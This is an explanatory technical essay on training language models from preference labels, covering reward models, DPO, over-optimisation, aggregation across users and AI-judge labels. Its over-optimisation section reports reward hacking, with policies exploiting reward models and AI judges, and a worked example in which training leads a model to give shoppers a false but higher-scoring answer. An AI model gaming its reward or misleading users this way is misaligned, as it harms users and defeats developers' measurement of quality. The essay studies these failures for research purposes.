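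Another reason to keep scores when estimating helpfulness is that expected user utility is a number for each response, so ranking responses by it cannot produce a cycle. If the labels form a cycle, they cannot all reflect the same utility, and a model that reproduces the cycle describes the annotators better without getting closer to what benefits the user. A developer who finds a cycle would do better to check whether annotators had different users in mind or changed their criterion from one pair to the next.

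Even without cycles, the choice of comparisons affects accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on general-purpose requests, using another reward model's judgments as the standard. The model trained on Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness data agreed with the standard 74% of the time, and the one trained on SHP agreed 78% of the time. The SHP model did better despite smaller gaps between its scores, apparently because the comparisons in SHP covered more of the differences that mattered in the test.

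### From scores to a policy

Once there is a score for each response, the developer trains the policy to produce high-scoring ones without moving too far from the starting model π₀. For each prompt, the objective is to maximise

Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) − η KL(π, π₀),

where KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y | x) ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), and both sums run over the responses. The weight η sets the price of moving away from π₀. The best policy has a simple form:

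π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/η) / Z(x).

The formula for π\* multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/η), then divides by Z(x) so that the results sum to one. This choice maximizes the objective, which can be rewritten as η ln Z(x) − η KL(π, π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π\*, because a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions. Adding a constant to every score multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so the missing zero point doesn't affect π\*.

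Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often. We set B's score at 0 and A's at 0.85. Expected user utility is, as before, −0.8 for A and −0.1 for B.

| η | Chance of A | Average score | Expected user utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.42 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.72 | −0.69 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.85 | −0.80 |

At η = 1, the policy gives A exactly as often as annotators chose it. With a smaller η, the policy favors the majority choice more strongly than the annotators did, and a response that 70% of them chose becomes nearly certain. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the limiting case, in which training without a penalty puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response.

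The same amplification helps when annotators are right. If only 30% had chosen A, training from an even start would raise expected utility to −0.31 at η = 1 and −0.21 at η = 0.5. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't affect whether the move raises or lowers expected utility.

A starting model that rarely gives A protects the shopper only if the optimisation is mild. If it gives A 1% of the time, that share rises to 2% at η = 1, 5% at η = 0.5 and 98% at η = 0.1.

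### The same target without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for the best policy and solve it for the score:

r(x, y) = η ln(π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + η ln Z(x).

Z(x) is hard to calculate, since it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. Putting the remainder into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

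L(π) = −average of ln σ(η ln(π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)) − η ln(π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x))).

In the television example, where the starting policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest when η ln(π(A)/π(B)) = 0.85. The probability of A is then 0.70 at η = 1 and 0.84 at η = 0.5, as before. DPO needs one fewer model and one fewer stage of training, but it uses the same labels and produces the same bad policy.

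The equivalence assumes that the policy can represent any set of probabilities, which a real language model cannot. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable parameter and can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. If most labels compare the first response with the third, DPO raises the probability of the first because it beats the third, and so lowers the probability of the second, the best response. The average reward falls below its starting value, even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Maximising the KL-penalised objective with the correct rewards couldn't lower the average, because leaving the policy unchanged is always an option. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO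 and RLHF* (2026) also proves that the two methods optimise different objectives when a certain condition fails.

Single labels also cause a problem for DPO. If the only label for a pair favours A, the DPO loss keeps falling as the probability of B approaches zero, whatever the value of η. Raheja and Pochhi discuss a variant, identity preference optimisation, that targets a fixed gap between the two responses, so training does not keep widening it.

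### Over-optimisation

In the television example, training makes responses worse from the start. More often, developers see responses improve early in training and get worse later. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model, in place of human annotators. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

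The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. One method of optimisation was best-of-n, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(a − bd)

for best-of-n, where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at d = a/2b. For reinforcement learning, the formula was d(a − b ln d). More labels and larger reward models generally gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than guesswork.

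Selection explains part of this. If a score is the true quality plus an error, the highest-scoring responses tend to have large errors in their favour. When quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of score corresponds to only half a point of quality on average. But quality still rises with score, so ordinary noise can't explain the later decline. Gao and colleagues recognised that something else must happen among the highest-scoring responses.

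Suppose, for example, that a third answer to the television shopper rambles without addressing the question, and half of all shoppers then buy a useless television, which gives the answer a utility of −0.5. The reward model scores this answer 0, the truthful answer 2 and the false answer 2.85. The starting policy produces the rambling answer 50% of the time, the truthful answer 49% and the false answer 1%.

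| η | Truthful | False | Average score | Expected user utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.49 | 0.01 | 1.01 | −0.31 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 1.80 | −0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 2.05 | −0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 2.50 | −0.51 |

The reward model correctly scores the truthful answer above the rambling one, but it scores the false answer, which is the worst of the three for the shopper, slightly higher still. At first, training mostly replaces the rambling answer with the truthful one, because the false answer is still rare. Stronger optimisation favours the false answer over both of the others, because its higher score then outweighs its rarity.

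Patterns other than rise and decline are possible. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that an error which adds the same amount to every score does no harm, however hard one optimises. Harm depends on whether the errors favour particular behaviours.

There is evidence that they do. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained reward models on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness labels, separately and together. Four of their tests pair a response that follows the instruction with one that looks helpful but is misleading or imprecise. Models trained only on helpfulness labels scored the right response higher in 21–41% of cases, depending on the test, compared with 50% for guessing. Models trained only on harmlessness labels did so in 64–74% of cases.

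Scores so far below chance suggest that training on helpfulness labels led these models to favour responses that look helpful, even when they are not. Training on harmlessness labels may not have produced better judges of helpfulness. On an easy set of ordinary requests, models trained on harmlessness labels picked the better response only 18% of the time, against 87% for those trained on helpfulness labels. A model that gives low scores to anything that looks like a full answer would do well on the misleading pairs without detecting what was wrong with them. All the reward models also started from small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and larger ones might make fewer of these errors.

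*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also reports over-optimisation in DPO and similar methods, even though they have no separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too when quality was measured by GPT-4's judgments.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of labels can support. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. If there are M comparisons, the policy may move a KL divergence of at most K from its start, and a share p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, then

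average gain ≤ s √(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The limit from K arises because a policy can concentrate only so much on the best responses while staying near its starting point. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. Once K exceeds roughly ln(pM), further optimisation brings no guaranteed gain and risks exploiting errors.

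In their experiments, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the labels and varied M from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score they could reach grew in line with √(ln M), which increases by only 40% over that range. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy, so the experiments don't show whether the same law holds for training on human labels.

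In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained policies using reward models fitted to human preferences. One policy replied to patients in counselling conversations, and its reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. Another policy wrote short stories. Both policies' reward scores rose throughout 200 training steps. On outside benchmarks, the counselling score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the creative writing score fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

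Neither habit would make a single response bad. A reader comparing two stories might reasonably prefer the one set in space. The harm appears only when every story is set in space, which a label on one pair of responses cannot record.

Baldo and colleagues used another language model to inspect samples during training and write penalties for habits the reward model seemed to encourage. The final benchmark scores rose to 3.80 and 60.5, above the best scores reached without penalties. Retraining the reward model on the habits they found did not prevent new exploitation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier work that repeatedly retraining on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

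The KL penalty has a mixed record. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 all failed to stop policies from exploiting the AI judge that supplied their rewards. One would expect this from the formula for the best policy, since η determines how strongly the policy responds to the scores but does not correct them. Stopping early is still worthwhile if the developer has an independent way to tell when quality has peaked.

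A gold reward model takes the place of the annotators, so a fall in its score can reveal only one kind of error, that the policy has moved away from what the simulated annotators would choose. In the first version of the television example, with only A and B, that never happens. The reward model predicts the annotators' choices perfectly, and a test against more of their choices would show steady improvement as the policy learned to tell shoppers about a television the store doesn't have.

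## Adding up across prompts and across users

Expected user utility is an average over prompts and users, so every utility in it has to be on the same scale. Preference labels don't guarantee this, so even a reward model that fits them perfectly can be wrong about how much a better answer matters on one prompt compared with another, or to one user compared with another.

### A common scale for prompts

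Suppose for now that everyone who sends a given prompt has the same utility function, and that the reward model has learned the relative utilities of the responses to each prompt correctly. Its score is then

r(x, y) = β(x) u(x, y) + c(x),

where c(x) is an arbitrary zero point and β(x) is the annotators' choice sharpness on that prompt. If P(x) is the share of requests that consist of prompt x, the average score of a policy is

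Σ P(x) π(y | x) r(x, y) = Σ P(x) β(x) π(y | x) u(x, y) + Σ P(x) c(x).

The last sum does not depend on π, so it cancels when we compare two policies. The sharpness β(x) does not cancel, because it multiplies the prompt's share of requests. A prompt on which annotators choose twice as sharply counts as if users sent it twice as often.

This does no harm if the developer can optimise each prompt alone. Because β(x) is positive, the response with the highest score also has the highest utility, and a policy that always gives that response is best under any weights. The weights matter when improving the response to one prompt makes the response to another worse. With a KL penalty, the best policy is proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(β(x) u(x, y)/η), as though each prompt had its own penalty weight of η/β(x).

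For example, suppose half of all requests are about whether two medicines are safe together and half are for help with an email. The right answer about the medicines is worth 10 and the dangerous one 0. A polished email is worth 1 and a clumsy one 0. For each prompt, the starting model gives the better response half the time and annotators pick the better response 73% of the time. The gap in score is therefore 1 for both prompts, and β(x) is 0.1 for the medicines and 1 for the email.

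| | Right answer on medicines | Polished email | Expected user utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| Trained on the scores, η = 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 4.02 |
| Trained on true utilities, same average KL divergence | 0.82 | 0.54 | 4.36 |

Training on the scores improves responses to both prompts equally and misses about a fifth of the possible gain. The same problem arises when a model is too small to learn both tasks well and has to do worse on one.

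Some training algorithms reweight prompts even when the scores are on the right scale. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the mean score from each score, and divides by the standard deviation of the scores. According to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), the division gives more weight to prompts whose scores vary little. It cancels β(x), because the standard deviation is proportional to β(x), but it also removes differences in stakes between prompts. If the reward model scored the gap between good and bad responses as 10 for the medicines and 1 for the email, GRPO would treat the two gaps as equal when half the samples for each prompt were good.

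When responses either pass or fail, the weight depends on how often the model succeeds. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that an improvement gets a weight of about 4.6 on a prompt the model solves 5% or 95% of the time, compared with 2 on one it solves half the time. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* found that leaving out the division improved both quality and variety in an experiment with a Bradley-Terry reward model. The paper's explanation is that the division magnifies small differences in score that are only noise.

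### Why rankings are not enough

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates the problem with two models and three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B improves the style of its answers to the other two, which is worth 0.2 per prompt. Model B wins on two prompts out of three, but model A is far better overall.

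They prove that no algorithm that uses only ordinal comparisons of responses can always select the best available model. In the proof, two developers choose between two models, one of which is better on prompt 1 and the other on prompt 2. The developers agree about which response to each prompt is better, but one cares more about prompt 1 and the other about prompt 2, so they prefer different models. Because their labels are identical, any such algorithm must select the same model for both developers, which will be the wrong choice for one of them.

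A companion result states that two reward functions r₁ and r₂ rank all policies in the same order if and only if r₁(x, y) = a r₂(x, y) + b(x), where the positive number a is the same for all prompts. To rank all policies, the labels would therefore have to determine the reward function up to a separate zero point for each prompt and one unit shared by all prompts.

The theorem covers the worst case. If one model is at least as good as the other on every prompt, rankings are enough to compare them. The proof also assumes that the label always goes to the better response. The Bradley-Terry model drops that assumption and estimates differences in utility from how often annotators disagree. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone will reject both an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, so the disagreement rate doesn't show how much worse the medical advice is. The untidy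 warning about medicines in the previous section raises the same problem.

To test whether training makes a model worse on some prompts in order to improve it on others, they tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons while training a model with DPO. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27 of the comparisons was higher at the end than at the start. This fits their account, though some of those 27 may have been mislabeled, and a better model should have a higher loss on mislabeled comparisons.

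Annotators could instead compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that Bradley-Terry theory allows this, and argues that such pairs tend to differ more in utility and so produce better labels. But these comparisons would put prompts on a common scale only if annotators judged how much good each response does. Someone who compares an excellent goldfish poem with a mediocre answer about medicines may well prefer the poem because it is a better example of its kind.

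### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people how much money a better response is worth to them. Their labellers saw two responses, picked the better one, and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. In some cases, labellers valued the improvement relative to a reference improvement rather than in money. Whitfill and Slocum collected over 25,000 of these judgments on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models, and from Anthropic's early preference data. Labellers reported that giving an amount took 6–10% longer than only picking a response.

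If w is the stated amount for moving from y to y′, the reward model minimises the average of

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)².

Another version of DPO fits the amounts directly. On held-out comparisons, its squared error in predicting the amounts was 55.92% lower than that of ordinary DPO, so the amounts contain information that a Bradley-Terry fit does not recover from the choices. But a model trained on stated amounts should predict them better than one trained without them, and the test doesn't show that either model's predictions are close to the benefit.

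A more direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on the amounts favoured the preferred model 92% of the time. This is good evidence that people's stated amounts fit their judgments of whole models, but both came from the same people, so it is not independent evidence that either is right.

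In a simulation where a reward model supplied the true utilities, training on exact differences in utility gave a 50% higher average reward than training on the choices alone. People can't supply exact differences, so the researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the real amounts.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | DPO with stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response favoured | 51.1% | 51.6% |
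| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, where the difference was one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where the difference was one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a test judged by an AI model | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, the model trained on amounts got about as many comparisons right overall, but more of the important ones. It did worse on style. These differences are small and are reported without significance tests, and the models scored about the same on tests of knowledge and truthfulness.

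The method assumes that the amounts labellers state reflect what they would really pay, though nobody paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found hypothetical and real payments to be broadly similar, but that finding may not carry over, because people have more experience of buying ordinary goods than of paying for better text. The method also assumes that utility is linear in money, so that an improvement worth $5 is five times as good as one worth $1. Finally, it assumes that labellers notice what is wrong with a response, since a labeller who doesn't realise that medical advice is dangerous will offer nothing to replace it.

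Only five people labelled the training data, with one labeller per comparison. On a small separate set, they agreed with each other about 67% of the time. The researchers divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation, so that nobody counted for more because they named larger sums. This is reasonable if all five judged similar mixtures of prompts. But if users were valuing improvements to their own requests, dividing this way would erase the difference in how much better answers matter to someone who asks about dangerous medicines and someone who asks only for poems.

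Whitfill and Slocum take the developer's preference as the target, so they do not have to combine different users' preferences. To measure expected user utility, a labeller would instead have to estimate how much the improvement is worth to the person who sent the prompt. If users were asked directly what they would pay, their answers would depend partly on their wealth. A poor student might offer $5 for information that decides whether they can go to college, while a rich student might offer $50 for a neater layout.

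### When users want different things

Suppose an assistant helps students apply to college, and many ask how to prepare. Response a leaves out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families, and response b explains it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use a case like this, to which we can add numbers. Seventy per cent of students don't need the grant and value a at 0.6 and b at 0.4. The other 30% value a at 0 and b at 0.6. The average utilities are

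a: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.42

b: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46.

Response b is better on average. Suppose every student chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model with a choice sharpness β of 5. Those who don't need the grant choose a with probability σ(5 × 0.2) = 0.73, and those who need it choose a with probability σ(5 × −0.6) = 0.05. Overall, a wins about 53% of comparisons (0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.05), so the reward model gives the higher score to a, and further training makes a more common.

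The mistake comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which is steep near zero and flattens out on both sides. The students who need the grant have three times as much at stake as the others, but their choice probability is only about twice as far from 50%, and that probability can't fall below zero however much they need the information.

| Choice sharpness β | Chance that a student who doesn't need the grant chooses a | Chance that a student who needs it chooses a | Overall share for a |
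|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.69 |

More careful choices make the result worse. When β is 1, students make many mistakes, but they make fewer when more is at stake, and b wins narrowly. When β is 20, almost everyone chooses the response that is better for them, so the labels show how many students prefer each response but almost nothing about how much each student cares.

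### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". Examples include a student's income, an annotator's reading of the instructions, and the random error in a single choice. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fit to data with hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule. The Borda count of a response is the average probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another response. With only two responses, this is the share of comparisons that each one wins.

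*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the best-fitting model gives higher scores to responses with higher Borda counts. In that model, the predicted chance that response y beats a randomly drawn response must equal the observed chance, or else changing y's score would improve the fit. The observed chance is y's Borda count, and the predicted chance rises with y's score. The proof assumes unlimited labels and a model that can give each response any score. It also assumes that both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same source, so it doesn't cover every way of choosing pairs.

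If people choose without error, the Borda count replaces each person's utility with a percentile. A response that a student ranks above 90% of the alternatives contributes 0.9, whether it pays for their education or saves them ten minutes. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours responses most people find acceptable over those with strong supporters and strong opponents, and that critics think this rewards blandness. Some developers first reduce repeated labels to a majority verdict, and the fit then follows Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority vote. This rule also picks response a in the grant example.

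Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count and average utility can rank responses in the same order even when people disagree. This happens if people's deviations from the average behave like independent draws from the same well-behaved distribution for every response. The grant example violates this condition, because the same students who gain from b lose from a. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons, even with unlimited labels. They don't consider it always safe to give more weight to strong preferences, because this could mean catering to the people with the most extreme ones.

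They propose detecting hidden context by training the reward model to output a range of scores for each response. They tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels. In one version of the method, the response explained 89% of the variation in scores with helpfulness labels alone and 77% with harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% when they mixed the two. The method can show a developer that people disagree about a response, but it doesn't identify which students need the grant.

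### How much utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the possible loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. For a given population of users, they divide the highest average utility any allowed policy could reach by the average utility of the policy that a training method produces. Choosing response a in the grant example gives a ratio of 0.46/0.42, or about 1.1. The method's distortion is this ratio in the worst case over all populations, so a distortion of 1 means the method does as well as possible for every population. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that every user follows a Bradley-Terry model with the same β.

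They compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which does not fit a score. It looks for a policy whose responses win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any other allowed policy. Let

D = (β/2) (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5.

| Method | No limit on distance from the starting model | With a limit on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
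| RLHF | At most D², and at least about β when β is large | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| Any method, with one label per user | At least D | At least D |

D measures how much the logistic curve bends between utility gaps of 0 and 1. It is the curve's slope at 0, which is β/4, divided by the slope of the straight line joining the curve's values at 0 and 1, which is σ(β) − 1/2. Since the Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with the best policy, its average utility is at least 1/D of the best policy's.

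No method can do better in general. For example, let β be 5, and suppose 20% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 80% value it at 0 and all others at 0.1. The special response has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but every pair of responses splits users almost exactly in half, so nobody can tell which response is special from one label per user.

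Nash learning therefore has a better guarantee, but it can still pick the worse response, as it does in the grant example, where a beats b. The guarantee is also modest. Gölz and colleagues estimate that β is about 4.6 if a user picks the worst possible response over the best 1% of the time. This gives a D of 2.34, so Nash learning is guaranteed at least 43% of the achievable average utility.

The exponential loss for RLHF comes from a special construction with three responses. One of them appears in almost every comparison annotators see, but the starting model hardly ever produces it. The scores of the other two depend almost entirely on how often each beats that response, and the reward model can rank them in the wrong order. The KL limit stops the policy from moving to the response that dominates the comparisons, leaving only the two that the reward model has misranked. Gölz and colleagues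 left open what happens when the compared responses come from the starting model itself.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) answered this question for RLHF with scores clipped to a limited range. The exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the responses in the data and those of the starting model. If B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities in the data and under the starting model, the distortion grows roughly as βB in a representative case. Without a mismatch, it grows in proportion to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

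The reply removes the most alarming result but not the loss that every method shares. It also gives developers a reason to collect labels on their own model's responses. A developer who reuses an existing reward model, as in the Rufus-Air recipe, may be training on scores learned from rather different responses.

Much of the loss disappears if the response can depend on which kind of user is asking. Giving *a* to the students who don't need the grant and *b* to those who do yields an average utility of 0.60, more than giving either response to everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to users whose settings or history place them in known groups, which may overlap. With enough labels, its method achieves the bound *D* for every group at once. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that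 the policy is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

A test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. An assistant that doesn't know a student's income could also ask whether cost is a concern.

### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) changes the reward model's loss instead. The usual loss fits the model to the share of people who choose each response. The new loss depends only on whether the person chose the response with the higher score, so the best-fitting model scores the majority's choice higher in each pair where possible.

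This recovers the correct order of average utilities if users' utilities are symmetric around the average, meaning that for every user who values a response more than average by some amount, another values it less by the same amount. Two responses with equal average utility then split the population in half, and any advantage in average utility produces a majority. Even under this condition, training with the usual loss can still get the order wrong when it fits many pairs with shared parameters. When the differences between responses are normally distributed, this loss gives most weight to users whose choices are close to random and almost none to those with very strong preferences.

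Aouad and colleagues tested the estimator on 200 simulated people. They gave GPT-4o-mini summaries of real people's survey answers and asked it how likely each person would be to prefer one response over the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The sign estimator disagreed with the simulated people's average utility on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for the usual loss. The angle between the learned and true average utility vectors fell from 63° to 41°. Symmetry did not hold exactly in this test, so the method can tolerate some asymmetry, though real people may differ from one another more than GPT-4o-mini's simulations of them do.

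The sign estimator doesn't help with the grant. The average gap between a and b is −0.04, with 70% of students 0.24 above that average and 30% of them 0.56 below it. This distribution is far from symmetric, and the majority still chooses a. Aouad and colleagues give a similar example to show how badly the usual method can fail. In it, 70% of users gain 1 from an option and 30% lose some larger amount M. The usual method picks the option however large M is, but the sign estimator would too.

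### Can utilities be compared between people?

All these averages assume that one student's 0.6 means the same as another's. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could establish this. We can observe what each person chooses, but those choices don't show whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's.

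Preference labels have this problem. Suppose the students who need the grant value b at 0.3 instead of 0.6, but choose twice as sharply, with a β of 10. They still choose a with probability σ(10 × −0.3) = 0.05, so every label has the same probability as before. But the average utility of b is now 0.37, which makes a the better response. No number of labels can distinguish students who value b at 0.6 from students who value it half as much but choose twice as sharply.

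Aouad and colleagues justify adding up utilities with John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. If individuals and society both satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, society treats everyone symmetrically, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, society must maximise the sum of individual utilities. But the axioms don't fix the unit of each person's utility, and treating people symmetrically means little until their units match. Harsanyi thought we could match them by imagining ourselves in another person's position, with that person's tastes, but the methods in this section rely on simpler assumptions.

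| Method | What makes different people's utilities comparable |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry fit, understood as a Borda vote | Nothing, if people choose without error: only each person's ranking counts |
| Distortion bounds of Gölz and colleagues and of Brodkey and colleagues | Everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and everyone has the same β |
| Sign estimator | Everyone's choices contain the same amount of noise, and utilities are symmetric around the average |
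| Stated amounts of money | Only the developer's preference counts, and each labeller's amounts have the same spread |

Robbins's doubt is hard to answer in close cases, such as 0.42 against 0.46, but it is less convincing when the stakes are very different. Few people would seriously doubt that losing the chance to go to college is worse for one student than reading an irrelevant paragraph is for another. We judge this from what happens to them, such as the debt or the lost degree, and a developer can use the same kind of evidence. Refusing to compare people isn't neutral, because the developer still has to choose a policy, and a vote that counts everyone's ranking equally gives the lost degree and the irrelevant paragraph the same weight.

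Using choice noise as the common unit is convenient but can be unfair to some users. Someone who reads the responses in a second language, or on a phone between other tasks, will choose less consistently than a careful reader with the same needs. A method that assumes the same β for everyone will therefore underestimate how much this person cares about the difference between responses.

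## Labels given by an AI judge instead of a person

So far, people have supplied almost all the labels. In RLAIF, a language model supplies them instead, and the rest of the training can stay the same. AI labels are cheap enough to collect for almost any pair of responses, but what they measure is less clear.

### How a judge model produces a label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The judge receives a text containing an instruction about what makes a response good, sometimes a few worked examples, the user's prompt, and two responses numbered 1 and 2. The text ends with "Preferred Response=". A language model gives every possible continuation a probability, so the researchers take its probabilities for "1" and "2" and scale them to sum to one. The result is a soft label, such as 0.7 for the first response and 0.3 for the second.

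AI judges tend to favour a response because of its position, so the researchers ask again with the order reversed and average the two results. Suppose a judge without this bias would give the television shopper's false answer, A, a probability of 0.70. With a strong bias towards the first response, the same judge might give A 0.95 when it is first and 0.24 when it is second. The average, 0.59, still favours A but understates the judge's unbiased preference.

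The researchers then fit the reward model with the usual loss, using the soft label in place of the share of annotators who chose each response. A soft label of 0.7 for A therefore leads to the same score gap as 70% of annotators choosing A, so one soft label can replace many human labels. However, the judge's 0.7 is one model's confidence rather than a share of people.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) treats soft labels as estimates of how likely people are to prefer one response to another, and changes DPO so that pairs with labels near 0.5 have little effect on training. With AI labels, this produced better responses than training on binary choices, especially when most labels indicated only moderate confidence.

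Developers can also ask the judge to reason before it answers. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this raised agreement with people's helpfulness labels from 67.8% to 69.1%. But by the end of its reasoning, the judge has usually chosen one response, which pushes the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, found that policies trained on such labels gave more extreme responses, and therefore limited the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6. A label of 0.6 implies a score gap of about 0.41, however much the difference between the responses matters.

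### Scoring one response at a time

Lee and colleagues also tried a variant without a reward model. The judge rates a single response from 1 to 10, and the score is the average rating, weighted by the judge's probabilities:

s(x, y) = Σ i P(i | x, y), summed over the ratings i.

If the judge gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the score is 7.1, the average weighted by those probabilities. This score, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, serves directly as the reward. A reward model trained on the starting policy's responses becomes less reliable as the policy changes, whereas the judge can score each new response. On helpful dialogue, human evaluators preferred the trained policy to the starting model 66% of the time, even though the starting model was also the judge.

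*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared direct scores with pairwise choices for ten judge models. For all ten, direct scores agreed with human labels on helpfulness more often than pairwise choices did, by 0.1 to 6.2 percentage points. Position bias may explain part of this gap. The researchers averaged the agreement rates for the two response orders, not the judge's probabilities, so a judge that always picked the first response would agree with the human labels half the time.

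Ordinary labels don't provide cardinal utilities, and a judge model's direct scores may not either, even though they look like them. The model, like a person, may grade each response only relative to others of its kind.

### From harmlessness to helpfulness

Constitutional AI made AI labels well known, but it used them only for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues first had a helpful model answer provocative prompts, criticise its answers according to a written principle, and rewrite them. They trained a new model on the rewritten answers. A judge model then compared pairs of the new model's responses, each time using one of 16 principles drawn at random. One principle was to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

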